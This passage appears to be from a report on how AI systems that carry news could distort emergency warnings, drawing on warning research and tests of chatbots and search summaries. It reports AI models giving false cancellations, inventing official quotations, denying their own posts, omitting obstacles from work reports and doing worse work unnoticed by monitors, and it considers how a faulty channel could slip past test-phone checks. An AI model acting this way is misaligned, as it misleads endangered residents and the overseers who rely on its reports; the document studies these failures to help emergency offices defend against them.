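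But an AI incident can be worse than a radiation leak in this respect. A leak produces no false reassurance, whereas the phones in the example city display a message that the water is back to normal, which looks to residents like evidence against the warning. People also tend to keep seeing their surroundings as normal despite evidence that they are not, and the faulty system's message gives them a reason to.

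Social cues are weaker too. Before a hurricane, people can see neighbours loading their cars, and several hurricane studies have linked the sight of others leaving to decisions to evacuate. Boiling water or ignoring a notification happens out of sight, so people can't tell how many of their neighbours are following the advice.

The remaining difficulties come from unfamiliarity. People who have lived through floods can remember what to do, but hardly anyone has a memory of an AI incident. Lindell and Perry suggest that some people have no specific beliefs about a hazard, only a general level of concern. That seems likely to be common with AI. A resident may worry a good deal about AI without being able to say how a language model could affect their drinking water. Lindell and Perry recommend long, open interviews to find out how people think about new technologies, such as nanotechnology.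 The same method would suit AI, and an emergency office could use it before drafting warnings.

An authority can replace some of the missing cues. It can tape over public drinking fountains or hand out bottled water at a school, so that people see others taking the threat seriously. It can also show a printed copy of the utility's notice next to a phone displaying the altered summary. This lets residents see the problem for themselves, which they could not do with radiation.

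### Why people check even a clear alert

The sociologists Turner and Killian described milling as a loosely organised activity, guided by norms that emerge within a group. According to PreventionWeb, Mileti used the term for how people seek and share information after a warning. People have sensible reasons for milling. Protective action takes time and money, the warning may be wrong, and household members have to agree. Mileti and Peek say that unless a warning clearly explains why people must respond immediately, they may wait for a second, third or fourth official one.

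Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 shows how strong the habit of milling is. The alert told people to take shelter immediately from an incoming missile. UGA's *Don't panic*, a University of Georgia account of a survey of island residents, reports that most respondents did not seek shelter at once but looked for more information, mainly from major news outlets and social media. Searching helped some of them learn that the alert was false. Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress for Hawaii, tweeted that it was an error, and 16% of respondents said they had seen and shared the tweet, according to UGA. Milling delays the response to a true warning, but it also protects people from a false one, so authorities shouldn't try to eliminate it.

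A warning can shorten the time people spend looking for and confirming information before they act. Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017) compared mobile alerts containing different amounts of information in *Milling and Public Warnings*. The longer messages made people less inclined to search for information and confirm it, presumably because the messages had already answered more of their questions.

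Some evidence suggests that warnings do not always prompt people to look for more information before acting, a behavior known as milling. In *A Walk in the Park?*, participants moved through a virtual city, and some received weather warnings from an app. Receiving a warning did not increase their intention to look for more information, but feeling anxious did. The simulation put nobody in danger, so it is a weak test of what people do when their lives are at stake. Still, the finding suggests that a calm resident might carry on as before without checking the warning.

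Researchers know less about how long milling lasts. Lindell and Perry divide the delay before an evacuation into mental preparation, which includes milling, and logistical preparation, such as packing and securing the house. The two can overlap, since one member of a household may pack while another is on the phone. They knew of no research on how long mental preparation takes. In January 2024 the French authorities sent a test tsunami alert to phones along the Mediterranean coast, with a link to a questionnaire. *A new dataset on milling time and public perception* (Douvinet, Atmani and colleagues, 2024) reports 9,446 complete answers. The questionnaire asked people how long they would take to evacuate and whether they had phoned someone, looked at social networks, visited the prefecture's website or called the town hall. Respondents had to click on an unfamiliar shortened link that could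 be mistaken for spam, so the most suspicious recipients are probably missing. An authority would most like to know about these people, because their suspicion makes them check.

For many AI incidents, the logistical part of responding would be short. Boiling water takes a few minutes and ignoring a notification takes no time, so nearly all the delay would come from deciding whether to believe the warning. Faster checking would therefore save a larger share of the total time than it does before a hurricane, when families still have to pack and board up windows.

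People may also find it harder to check a warning. York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies* describes how people check "vertically", with government and reputable media, and "horizontally", with friends, family and neighbours. Checking takes longer when the information is more complex. In the example city, both kinds of check may rely on the faulty model, because a neighbour who has read the same false summary will confirm it in good faith.

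### How well the model predicts what people do

A model with so many stages can describe almost any behaviour in hindsight, so it matters whether its parts predict anything. In *Returning Home after Decontamination?*, Rasmussen and Wikström (2022) tested the model on radiation, the best-studied hazard that people cannot see. They emailed a survey to 3,800 Swedish adults, and 2,291 took part. Respondents imagined that a nuclear accident had contaminated their neighbourhood, and that the authorities had cleaned it and declared their homes safe. Some 57% said they were not very likely or not at all likely to stay.

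Rasmussen and Wikström report their results as odds ratios. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 8 would raise those odds to 2, or a chance of about 67%. Respondents who strongly believed that the authorities could make homes safe had 75 times the odds of giving a more favourable answer about staying than those who believed it least. The ratio for trust in the authorities to give correct information was 7.8. The largest ratio, 152, was for worry about radioactive substances in the home even when measurements showed harmless levels, which was associated with answers in favour of leaving.

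These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Saying you would be very worried about radiation in a home with harmless readings is close to saying you wouldn't live there. The survey compares the most extreme answers, and it tests each attitude in a separate regression, so it may count the same effect under several overlapping attitudes. The decision is also hypothetical and slow, unlike deciding whether to drink the next glass of water. The results are most useful for the end of an incident, because an official all-clear such as "we have fixed the model" may fail to persuade people who couldn't see the threat in the first place.

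Other tests have given mixed results. Heath, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness*, surveyed 400 residents of a petrochemical community by telephone in each of four years between 1995 and 2012 to find out what predicted the intention to stay indoors with the windows shut during a chemical release. Beliefs about the protective action and the norms of the people and organisations involved predicted this intention, but the perceived threat did not. Residents' opinions of Wally Wise Guy, a cartoon character who advises people to shelter in place, predicted their intentions better than how dangerous they thought the chemicals were.

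By contrast, two reviews covering 64 hurricane studies between them concluded that perceived threat predicted evacuation better than other variables, while beliefs about protective actions had very low correlations with evacuation. *Evacuate or social distance?* (Wu, Murphy and colleagues) cites both reviews. *Toward a multi-stage model of hurricane evacuation decision* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2017) found that households' decisions before Hurricanes Katrina and Rita depended most directly on the wind damage they expected and the obstacles to leaving, which generally fits the model.

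The difference may depend on what people already know. Nearly everyone on the Gulf Coast accepts that driving inland protects them from a hurricane, so doubts about whether leaving works can't explain much of the variation in who leaves. It is much less obvious that a closed window will stop a cloud of gas. If this explanation is right, an AI incident should resemble the chemical plant case, at least at first, because most people wouldn't know whether the recommended action worked.

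A survey from the Covid-19 pandemic supports this to some extent. Maghelal, Lindell and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder’s response to COVID-19 using Protective Action Decision Model*, questioned 329 students and employees of a Saudi university between May and July 2020 about six precautions, such as masks and handwashing. Taking the precautions had a correlation of 0.63 with believing they worked, but only 0.18 with the average trustworthiness people assigned to their sources of information. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Personal characteristics and opinions of the sources together explained 18% of the variation in behaviour. Adding belief in the precautions raised this to 43%.

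The source may still matter. Opinions of the health ministry correlated at 0.58 with belief in the precautions, so a credible ministry may have persuaded people that masks worked, and that belief may have led them to wear one. But a survey taken at a single time can't establish the order of events, and people who already wore masks may have come to think better of the ministry that recommended them. The sample also consisted of volunteers, and Lindell helped develop the model being tested.

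Lindell and Perry acknowledge that some parts of their model have extensive support, others have conflicting findings and some are largely untested. They expected people's opinions of a source to affect behaviour only by changing their sense of risk, but the few studies that tested this kind of indirect effect found that it was only part of the explanation. They write that "it still is not entirely clear what motivates people to take protective action". The model is therefore more useful as a checklist of what can go wrong than for forecasting how many residents will boil their water. Many people do not comply even with mandatory orders. *Household hurricane evacuation during a dual-threat event* (Greer, Huntsman and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey after Hurricane Floyd in which 64% of respondents in the evacuation zone had obeyed the order to leave.

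### Whom people believe

Psychologists have long divided a source's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. An expert source knows what is happening and understands the causes and effects involved. A trustworthy source is fair, unbiased, accurate and willing to tell the whole story. Lindell and Perry add responsibility for protection, or who people think should keep them safe. Believing that this is someone else's job can discourage people from acting. Researchers once attributed Californians' poor preparation for earthquakes to their belief that the federal government was mainly responsible for dealing with earthquakes. Residents who assume that an AI system's developer will deal with an incident may likewise do nothing themselves.

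People disagree about who is credible, so Mileti and Peek reject the common advice to have a single spokesperson. They recommend that a mix of scientists, reputable organisations and public officials give the same message, separately or as a panel.

Some arithmetic shows why agreement between sources can be so persuasive. Suppose a resident has some vague reason to worry about the water on 100 mornings, and it is unsafe on 10 of them. A source that is right 90% of the time will correctly report unsafe water on 9 of the 10 bad mornings and wrongly report it on 9 of the 90 good ones. A resident who hears that the water is unsafe should therefore put the chance at 9 in 18, or 50%.

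A second source that is equally reliable and independent of the first will agree with about 8.1 of the 9 true alarms but only 0.9 of the 9 false ones. If it also says the water is unsafe, the chance that the water is unsafe rises to 90%. Each such source that agrees multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. If the second source is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 50%. If it is independent and says the water is safe, the chance falls back to the original 10%.

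People don't do this calculation when they hear a warning, and real sources are seldom equally reliable. But it shows that sources in an AI incident are independent only if their information has different origins. If a mayor, a minister and a newsreader all repeat the developer's account, the public has only one piece of evidence. The employees who compared phones in the example city deserve more weight than their job titles suggest, because their evidence doesn't come from the developer.

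### Five possible speakers

No survey published in 2025 or 2026 is known to have asked people whom they would believe in the first hours of an AI incident. General opinion polls about AI are a poor substitute, because someone may distrust technology companies as a rule and still believe one that admits to a fault. The nearest recent evidence comes from other hazards, such as the Saudi survey by Maghelal and colleagues. On a scale from 1 to 5 that combined knowledge, trustworthiness, responsibility and how far people relied on each source, the average scores were:

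- Ministry of Health, 4.39
- government officials in general, 3.33
- immediate family, 3.14
- news media, 2.94
- friends and relatives, 2.65
- social media, 2.41

The gap between the health ministry and other officials is the most useful result for AI warnings. Respondents distinguished between parts of the government and favoured the one that dealt with disease. This fits earlier research that Maghelal and colleagues cite, in which a source's credibility depended on its credentials and its record on the job. The figures come from one university in one country in 2020, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. An emergency office could easily ask its own residents the same four questions about the five speakers below.

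The developer knows most about the system and has the most obvious interest in what people believe about it. A company facing lawsuits may play down a fault, while one raising money may play it up, as some people suspected of OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. People may reasonably trust an admission that hurts the company more than a reassurance that helps it. At Three Mile Island, according to research that Mileti and Peek cite, people who knew an employee of Metropolitan Edison, the plant's operator, were less likely to evacuate. A friend's loyalty to the company may have misled them, or they may have been better informed, since far more people left than officials had advised. Residents could not tell which at the time, and people who know an engineer at an AI company would have the same difficulty.

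The developer is therefore most useful as a source of evidence. It can tell officials which products use the faulty model and when the fault began, and it can let outsiders check this information. The public has much more reason to believe that "only notifications are affected" if somebody outside the company has tested the other products.

A national AI agency or task force is the natural counterpart of a health ministry and can speak for the whole country, but it has almost no record for people to judge. People can judge a health ministry by its vaccination campaigns and its handling of food poisoning outbreaks. Cal OES has an advantage over an AI agency because Californians can judge it by its work on wildfires and earthquakes.

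Local emergency managers usually know little about AI, but they know the streets, the hospitals and the water supply, and protecting residents is clearly their job. The evidence from the chemical plant and the pandemic suggests that people need to be convinced that the recommended action works. A water engineer can explain why boiling water kills bacteria without knowing how a language model works. A local official is therefore better suited than an AI expert to give the instruction, provided that somebody else can vouch for what the official says about the AI system.

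Outside scientists are well placed to check a warning. They have expertise and, if the developer doesn't pay them, less reason to distort the truth. They rarely need to settle whether AI could escape human control altogether. For example, a university team can give a utility's notice to an AI assistant 200 times and count how often it answers wrongly. Because outsiders have limited access, they may be able to confirm the fault but not find its cause or say which other products share it. They should also disclose any funding from AI companies before someone else reveals it.

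Broadcasters mostly pass on what others know, and the Saudi respondents rated the news media higher for knowledge than for trustworthiness. Even so, in Maghelal and colleagues' regressions, a good opinion of the news media predicted taking precautions, whether or not the model included belief in the precautions. People also turn to broadcasters unprompted, as they did in Hawaii. A broadcaster can bring the mayor, the water engineer and a computer scientist into one studio, which is close to the panel that Mileti and Peek recommend. It can also act as an independent source by reporting what its own staff saw when they compared several phones.

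None of these speakers can rely on general goodwill, and even a popular agency has to convince people that the particular threat concerns them. *Risk perceptions, government role, and public protective behavior*, a study of environmental health hazards, found that people's sense of risk was directly related to what they did to protect themselves, while their view of the government's competence was not.

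### When officials contradict one another

On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. The two statements are compatible, because a government may want a task force on AI without believing that AI will kill everyone. But few people remember statements so precisely, and someone who receives an AI warning a few weeks later may recall only the word "hoax".

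That would affect the first of Lindell and Perry's questions, whether the threat is real, though probably not equally for everyone. The president's supporters might dismiss a warning that seems to contradict him, and some opponents might believe an exaggerated one for the same reason. Nobody has measured either effect for AI. The statements were also about AI in general and came months or years before any harm, whereas a warning concerns one system on one day. They are therefore less damaging than a senior official saying on television during the incident that the water is safe.

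Officials can also contradict each other when each is right about their own hazard. In August 2020, Hurricane Laura struck Texas and Louisiana during the Covid-19 pandemic. People on the coast heard advice to leave and shelter with others because of the storm, and to stay at home and keep their distance because of the virus. Wu and colleagues sent questionnaires by post to 4,800 households in the evacuation areas and received 304 replies. Just over half of the respondents had evacuated. They were more likely to have left if they expected more harm from the hurricane, and less likely if they expected more harm from the virus.

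The sample may not represent the coast well, since the response rate was about 7% and the average age was 60. Greer and colleagues, who also surveyed households threatened by Laura, found that many of their Covid-19 measures affected evacuation only through other factors. Still, both analyses suggest that people weigh the advice they hear against other advice rather than simply obeying the latest order.

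Conflicts of this kind could easily arise in the example city. The emergency office tells residents not to rely on what their phones say about the water, but the water utility keeps sending updates by phone, as it always has. The banks ask customers who doubt a message to visit a branch, while the central bank, worried about queues, asks them to stay away. Each instruction makes sense to the body that issues it. A resident who receives all of them has good reason to keep checking, and may go on drinking the water in the meantime.

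Officials can remove some of these conflicts by agreeing on the advice before anyone speaks. For the rest, Mileti and Peek recommend that an updated message repeat what officials said before, state what has changed and explain why. A government that has called AI risks exaggerated could follow this advice by saying that it still doubts the more extreme predictions but has confirmed a fault in one named system. A local office has a simpler option, which is to warn about the water and the altered notices, show the evidence for both, and take no position on whether AI is dangerous in general. Residents can then accept the advice to boil their water even if they think AI risk is a hoax.

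## What feeds, search summaries and chatbots do to a warning

Residents can weigh the emergency office's advice only if it reaches them roughly as the office issued it. Feeds, search summaries and chatbots damage warnings in different ways, and researchers have measured some of these errors much better than others.

### How many people get news this way

Social media and video networks are now the most widely used source of news across 48 countries and territories, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Some 54% of respondents use them for news, compared with 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own websites and apps. 12% use no other source, twice the share in 2020. A warning will probably not reach these people unless a ranking system shows it to them, their phone sounds an alert or somebody tells them.

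Far fewer people use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% call AI their main source of news.

These figures describe ordinary weeks. *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,560 US adults. When news breaks, 36% go first to their preferred news organisation, 28% to a search engine, 19% to social media and 1% to a chatbot. The table gives the answers by age. Its last row comes from a separate Pew survey, *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026).

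| US adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go first to a news organisation | 14% | 27% | 47% | 59% |
| Go first to a search engine | 41% | 33% | 24% | 15% |
| Go first to social media | 31% | 24% | 14% | 6% |
| Go first to a chatbot | 2% | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Ever read AI search summaries | 72% | 68% | 59% | 38% |

Among adults, 48% turn first to search engines, social media or chatbots. The share is 74% for those under 30 and about 21% for those over 64. A fault in these channels would therefore mislead many more young residents of the example city than old ones.

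Chatbots probably matter more during milling, when people try to confirm a warning before acting on it, than as the first place people turn. The Reuters Institute found that among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask whether a source is reliable.

### Ranked feeds

A ranking system starts with all the posts a user could see and a record of what that user has done before. It estimates how likely the user is to like, share or reply to each post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and sorts the posts by the total. In 2023 Twitter, now X, published its weights, which gave a like 0.5 and a reply 13.5. X has changed its system since, but the old numbers illustrate the method. Leaving out the other terms,

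score = 0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply)

Suppose a resident has a 1% chance of liking the utility's boil-water notice and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. The notice scores 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 13.5, or 0.0185. Another post alleges that the city is hiding a poisoning, and the resident has a 2% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of replying. That post scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5, or 0.145, nearly eight times as much. A resident who reads the notice and boils their water without liking or replying does what the utility wanted but adds almost nothing to the notice's score.

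Feed ranking affects when people see a warning, and whether they see it at all, but doesn't change its wording. The delay can also do harm at the end of an incident. A notice that slowly collects replies may reach the top of a resident's feed two days later, after the utility has declared the water safe, so the resident sees the two official posts in the wrong order.

Operators can change all this quickly. Meta said in 2025 that it would show more news on Facebook, and the Reuters Institute thinks this probably raised the share of people who get news there, which is now 43%. A company that can show more news across a whole platform can also put one notice at the top of every feed in a city, if its staff still control the ranking system. Researchers know little about how long ranking delays an official warning, partly because outsiders cannot see other people's feeds.

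### Automated moderation

Moderation systems decide whether a post may appear. A program examines the text, the links and the account's recent behaviour, and estimates the chance that the post is spam, a scam or a breach of some other rule. If that estimate exceeds a set threshold, the program deletes the post, keeps it out of recommendations or adds a label. The author may be notified, but readers either see no sign of the post or see it with a label that casts doubt on it.

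A genuine warning looks rather like spam, because several accounts publish the same urgent text within minutes, with a link that hardly anyone has clicked before. In March 2020, Facebook deleted many users' posts linking to legitimate articles about Covid-19 and blamed a fault in an anti-spam system. Cruder rules can also block warnings. In April 2023, the US National Tsunami Warning Center announced that it could no longer post every warning on Twitter because the company had limited automated posts. Twitter exempted public alert services the following month.

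Posting more copies of a warning is a poor defence against filtering errors. If the city, the utility and 40 schools publish identical text, a filter that misclassifies one copy is likely to misclassify the rest. Different wording from each body would avoid this, but residents might wonder whether the advice had changed.

### Search summaries

When someone types a question into a search engine, a language model may read some web pages and write a short answer above the links. Google's version, AI Overviews, reaches more than 2 billion people. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covers 55,393 trending searches run over 40 days in March and April 2026. A summary appeared for 13.7% of all searches but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. So a resident who types "tap water notice" will probably get only links, while one who types "is the tap water safe" will probably get a summary.

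According to the Reuters Institute, Google disables AI Overviews for certain news searches, particularly about breaking or developing stories, and shows a row of news articles instead. This should keep many early errors off the results page. But summaries still appear for background questions related to the news, and a resident's most practical question may look like one. For example, the general answer to "Does boiling water remove chemicals?" could be wrong for the particular contaminant in the pipes.

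The researchers also split the summaries into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Suppose a summary of the boil-water notice makes five claims: which districts, what to do, why, until when, and on whose authority. If each claim independently has an 11% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − 0.89⁵, or 44%. The real figure is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in bad summaries. Unsupported claims can also be true. Only a small fraction were fabricated, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

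In July 2026, NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. By that standard, AI summaries failed more often than ordinary links, and chatbots failed less often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's mostly did not.

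Google disputed the method, saying that many of the failed answers offered useful context and that people rarely ask questions that assume a false claim is true. The second objection is somewhat persuasive for propaganda, but such questions would be common in an emergency, because many residents would have just read the false claim on their phones.

### Chatbots

A chatbot with web access turns a user's question into one or more searches, reads some of the results and writes a fluent answer, perhaps with links. A true warning can fail to reach the user accurately if the chatbot finds the wrong page or an old one, or misreports the right one.

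On July 29, 2025, after an earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast, Hawaii came under a tsunami warning at 2:43 p.m. That evening Grok, the chatbot built into X, wrote that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe". But the warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m., and the waves did not reach the islands until later in the evening. Four minutes after posting the false cancellation, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports these details. The waves did little damage, and nobody knows whether anyone stayed on the beach because of Grok.

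Users complained about Google's summaries that night too, although at least one critic had added "+ai" to the search to make a summary appear. Google replied that its search now showed a dedicated alert feature for the tsunami. That feature is the better precedent because it gives people the current official status without relying on a model to infer it.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest tests of how chatbots handle the news. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers collected in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problems were with sourcing (31% of answers), accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini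 had significant problems in 76% of its answers, and the other three in 30% to 37%.

The 45% would exaggerate the danger to a warning, because it includes answers with correct facts and poor links. Some questions, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, also leave more room for a grader's judgement than a boil-water notice would. The graders also worked for organisations with an interest in how AI companies use their reporting. Two more specific findings are more relevant to emergencies. Even leaving sourcing aside, 47% of the assistants' answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems. The assistants also refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, although in the first hour of an incident the right answer is often that nobody knows yet.

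In the BBC's part of the study, the share of the assistants' answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and no new edition seems to have appeared.

The closest thing to a successor is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026). On each of 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages and gave them to six models with web search on. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. GPT-5 got 85.0%, and an older, smaller OpenAI model got 69.0%. Without answers to choose from, the models did 16% to 17% worse on average. Newer models have come out, so the scores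 matter less than the pattern of mistakes.

More than 70% of the mistakes came from finding the wrong page or no useful page. When a model found the right page, it usually gave the right answer. Suzgun and colleagues point out that the BBC is easy for search systems to find and that less prominent outlets would probably fare worse. A water utility is much less prominent, and its notice may be in a PDF on a site that search engines visit once a week, while last year's news story about a burst main comes up at once. The utility could reduce this kind of error itself by putting the current notice on a plain web page at a permanent address and dating every update.

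The same models did far worse when a question contained a false detail. Accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. In the example city, a resident who has seen the altered summary might ask the assistant, "Why did they lift the boil notice this morning?" A weak model may supply a reason even though the notice is still in force, and the resident then has two mistaken messages that seem to confirm each other.

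NPR found chatbots more robust. On average they corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time, and when a question assumed that Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. Propaganda may be easier to correct than a false detail about this morning's water supply, because fact-checkers had already written about these stories. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports worse results from Forum AI, a company that put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections.

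Averages also hide mistakes about time and place, and a warning depends on both. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were reliable, but that chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current. Several also described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In the example city, a chatbot could make the same kind of error by dropping "north of the river" from the warning. Half the city would then boil water needlessly. If the chatbot had instead found a notice about the southern districts and applied it to the whole city, people in the north might keep drinking unsafe water.

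### Notification summaries

Some phones use a small language model to condense several notifications from an app into a line or two. The summary appears beside the app's icon, as if the app had sent it.

Apple introduced such summaries in 2024. That December, one falsely told users that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of an American health insurer, had shot himself, and the BBC complained. The same notification summarized two other BBC stories correctly, which probably made the false one more believable. A summary of *New York Times* alerts read "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps. It later brought them back as an option, with a warning that they may change a headline's meaning.

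The second error, which dropped the warrant but kept the arrest, shows how shortening a true message can make it false without inventing anything. Qualifications are the part most likely to be cut, and in a warning the qualification may be the instruction. A notice that reads "Water supply back to normal pressure, continue to boil until tests are complete" could lose its second half.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often this happens, because each summary appears on one person's phone and leaves no public record. The BBC could complain only because somebody noticed and took a screenshot. Residents are less likely than BBC journalists to notice an error, because they don't know what the original said.

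### Translation

Translation systems usually translate messages automatically, sometimes without the sender's knowledge. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. No officer who could read Arabic had looked at the post before the arrest. The police released him after a few hours.

Milder errors are harder to catch. The US National Weather Service has traditionally used the Spanish word *aviso* for "warning", its term for danger that is imminent or already happening. *¿Aviso o Alerta?* (Trujillo-Falcón et al., 2022) found that many Spanish speakers in the United States take *aviso* to mean something less urgent. A translation program that follows the official glossary will repeat the mistake in every warning it translates.

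Chatbots may also answer in one language from sources in another. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other five languages. The models wrote good Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Residents who ask in a minority language about the water may therefore get an answer based on national English-language coverage that leaves out the street names. People who depend on translation also have fewer ways to check the answer.

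### Drafting tools in warning offices

Some offices now also use AI to write or translate the warning before sending it. A duty officer enters notes about the incident, a model returns a draft that fits the space available (360 characters for a US phone alert), and the officer edits and sends it. Used well, this gets the warning out minutes sooner.

Using AI to prepare warnings also makes an agency dependent on it. The US National Weather Service used AI software from the company Lilt to translate its forecasts and warnings. When the contract lapsed in April 2025, the service stopped issuing automated translations for several weeks. In January 2026, the *Washington Post* reported, a Weather Service office posted a wind forecast on an AI-generated map that showed Idaho towns that don't exist, including "Orangeotild". Local readers would notice that mistake. Naming the wrong real town would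 be more dangerous, because only the people left out would see the error.

Few researchers have tested such tools in live warnings. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a European review, devotes a section to where not to use AI. In an AI incident, an obvious candidate is using the faulty model to draft the emergency office's notices. If the example city does this, the model can alter the warning before anyone sends it, and staff who compare the notice with what residents see on their phones would find no difference. To catch the change, the office would have to compare the notice with the water engineer's original report, so somebody has to keep a copy that the model has not processed.

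### Crises since 2024

People have also used AI to mislead the public during emergencies. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a British research centre, identified at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI information threats played a role. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) lists the Southport murders in England and the Bondi Beach attack in Australia among them. The tactics included deepfakes, networks of automated accounts that imitate people, and data poisoning (planting false material in the sources AI models learn from). Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* reports that CETaS researchers also warn about the growing use of chatbots after such events.

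The count shows that such threats recur, but it doesn't measure how much harm they do. "Played a role" can cover anything from one fake video to a campaign that helped start a riot, and we can't judge how common the threats are without knowing how many crises had none. In most of the cases, people misused AI to add false messages to channels that otherwise worked. Officials in Southport, for example, could still publish a correction and expect it to appear as written.

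### When the channel is compromised

There is no known case of a compromised channel altering an official public warning. Any account of what one might do is therefore an inference from ordinary faults, and that inference is stronger for some patterns than for others.

| Pattern | Closest observed case | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | A chatbot producing gibberish; models leaving problems out of reports on their work | A system that drops warnings and otherwise works normally |
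| Contradiction | Grok's false tsunami cancellation | A system that contradicts every notice on one subject |
| Impersonation | Deepfakes in crises; invented official quotations in chatbot answers | A system that invents official statements throughout an emergency |
| Different stories | Opposite answers from Grok four minutes apart | A system that chooses who receives which version |

The closest known case of a news-carrying AI system misbehaving across a whole platform is from July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X. Its developer, xAI, had added instructions over a weekend, including one not to avoid politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. The company removed that instruction the following Tuesday, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI said in a statement, quoted by the software developer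 Willison (2025), that it had needed several experiments to find which lines were responsible. It blamed three, including one that told Grok to reply "just like a human".

A few sentences of instructions had changed what a chatbot told the public in ways their writers had not foreseen. The writers found out quickly because the replies were public and outrageous. They could have taken much longer to notice if the chatbot had been sending bland, private messages about tap water.

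A missing warning is easy to notice when the whole system fails. In August 2026 Grok sent some users nonsense, mainly on one version of its website, according to the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026). Selective omission is much harder to notice. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest models sometimes failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, and that its monitors had mostly missed an earlier model doing worse work on some tasks without saying so. These cases show that a capable model can leave out something important and still produce a result that looks complete. They involved work assignments rather than news summaries, so they don't show how often a model would leave out a warning. An emergency office that checks test phones should keep a list of the notices that ought to appear, because staff who look only for altered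 messages will miss the absent ones.

**Contradiction** has the firmest evidence because it already happens. Full Fact reported that when the Metropolitan Police shared a video of a rally in London, Grok told users it was footage of a 2020 protest. This case concerned a single event, and correct answers were available elsewhere, but a compromised system could repeat a contradiction to everyone who asked.

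**Impersonation** of officials usually means that an outsider copies a voice or a face, or forges an alert. An AI-mediated channel can also attribute to officials things they never said, with no outsider involved. In the EBU study, 12% of the answers that contained direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations. When the BBC asked Perplexity about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, the answer included a statement from a city council spokesperson that the journalists could not find anywhere and that appeared to be made up. The statement was plausible, and an invented one from the water utility would be too.

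**Different stories for different users** can also arise without malice. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots asked about the same events drew on noticeably different sources, so the choice of chatbot affects which facts a person hears. A chatbot's answer can also change when someone challenges it. After the Texas floods of July 2025, a Grok post blamed budget cuts for inadequate warnings. When users objected, Grok replied that a screenshot of the post was fabricated. Residents may therefore disagree even about what the assistant said.

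Variation of this kind makes a fault harder for an emergency office to find. Suppose the office watches 30 test phones. If the system alters a notice on 10% of phones at random, the chance that all 30 show the correct text is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the office will almost certainly find the fault. If it alters the notice on 1% of phones, the chance is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, and the office will probably miss the fault, even though thousands of people in a city of a million could see altered text. The calculation doesn't hold if the system treats the office's phones differently from residents' phones. In that case, reports from the public would be better evidence than the office's own test.

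### Could a chatbot talk people out of a warning?

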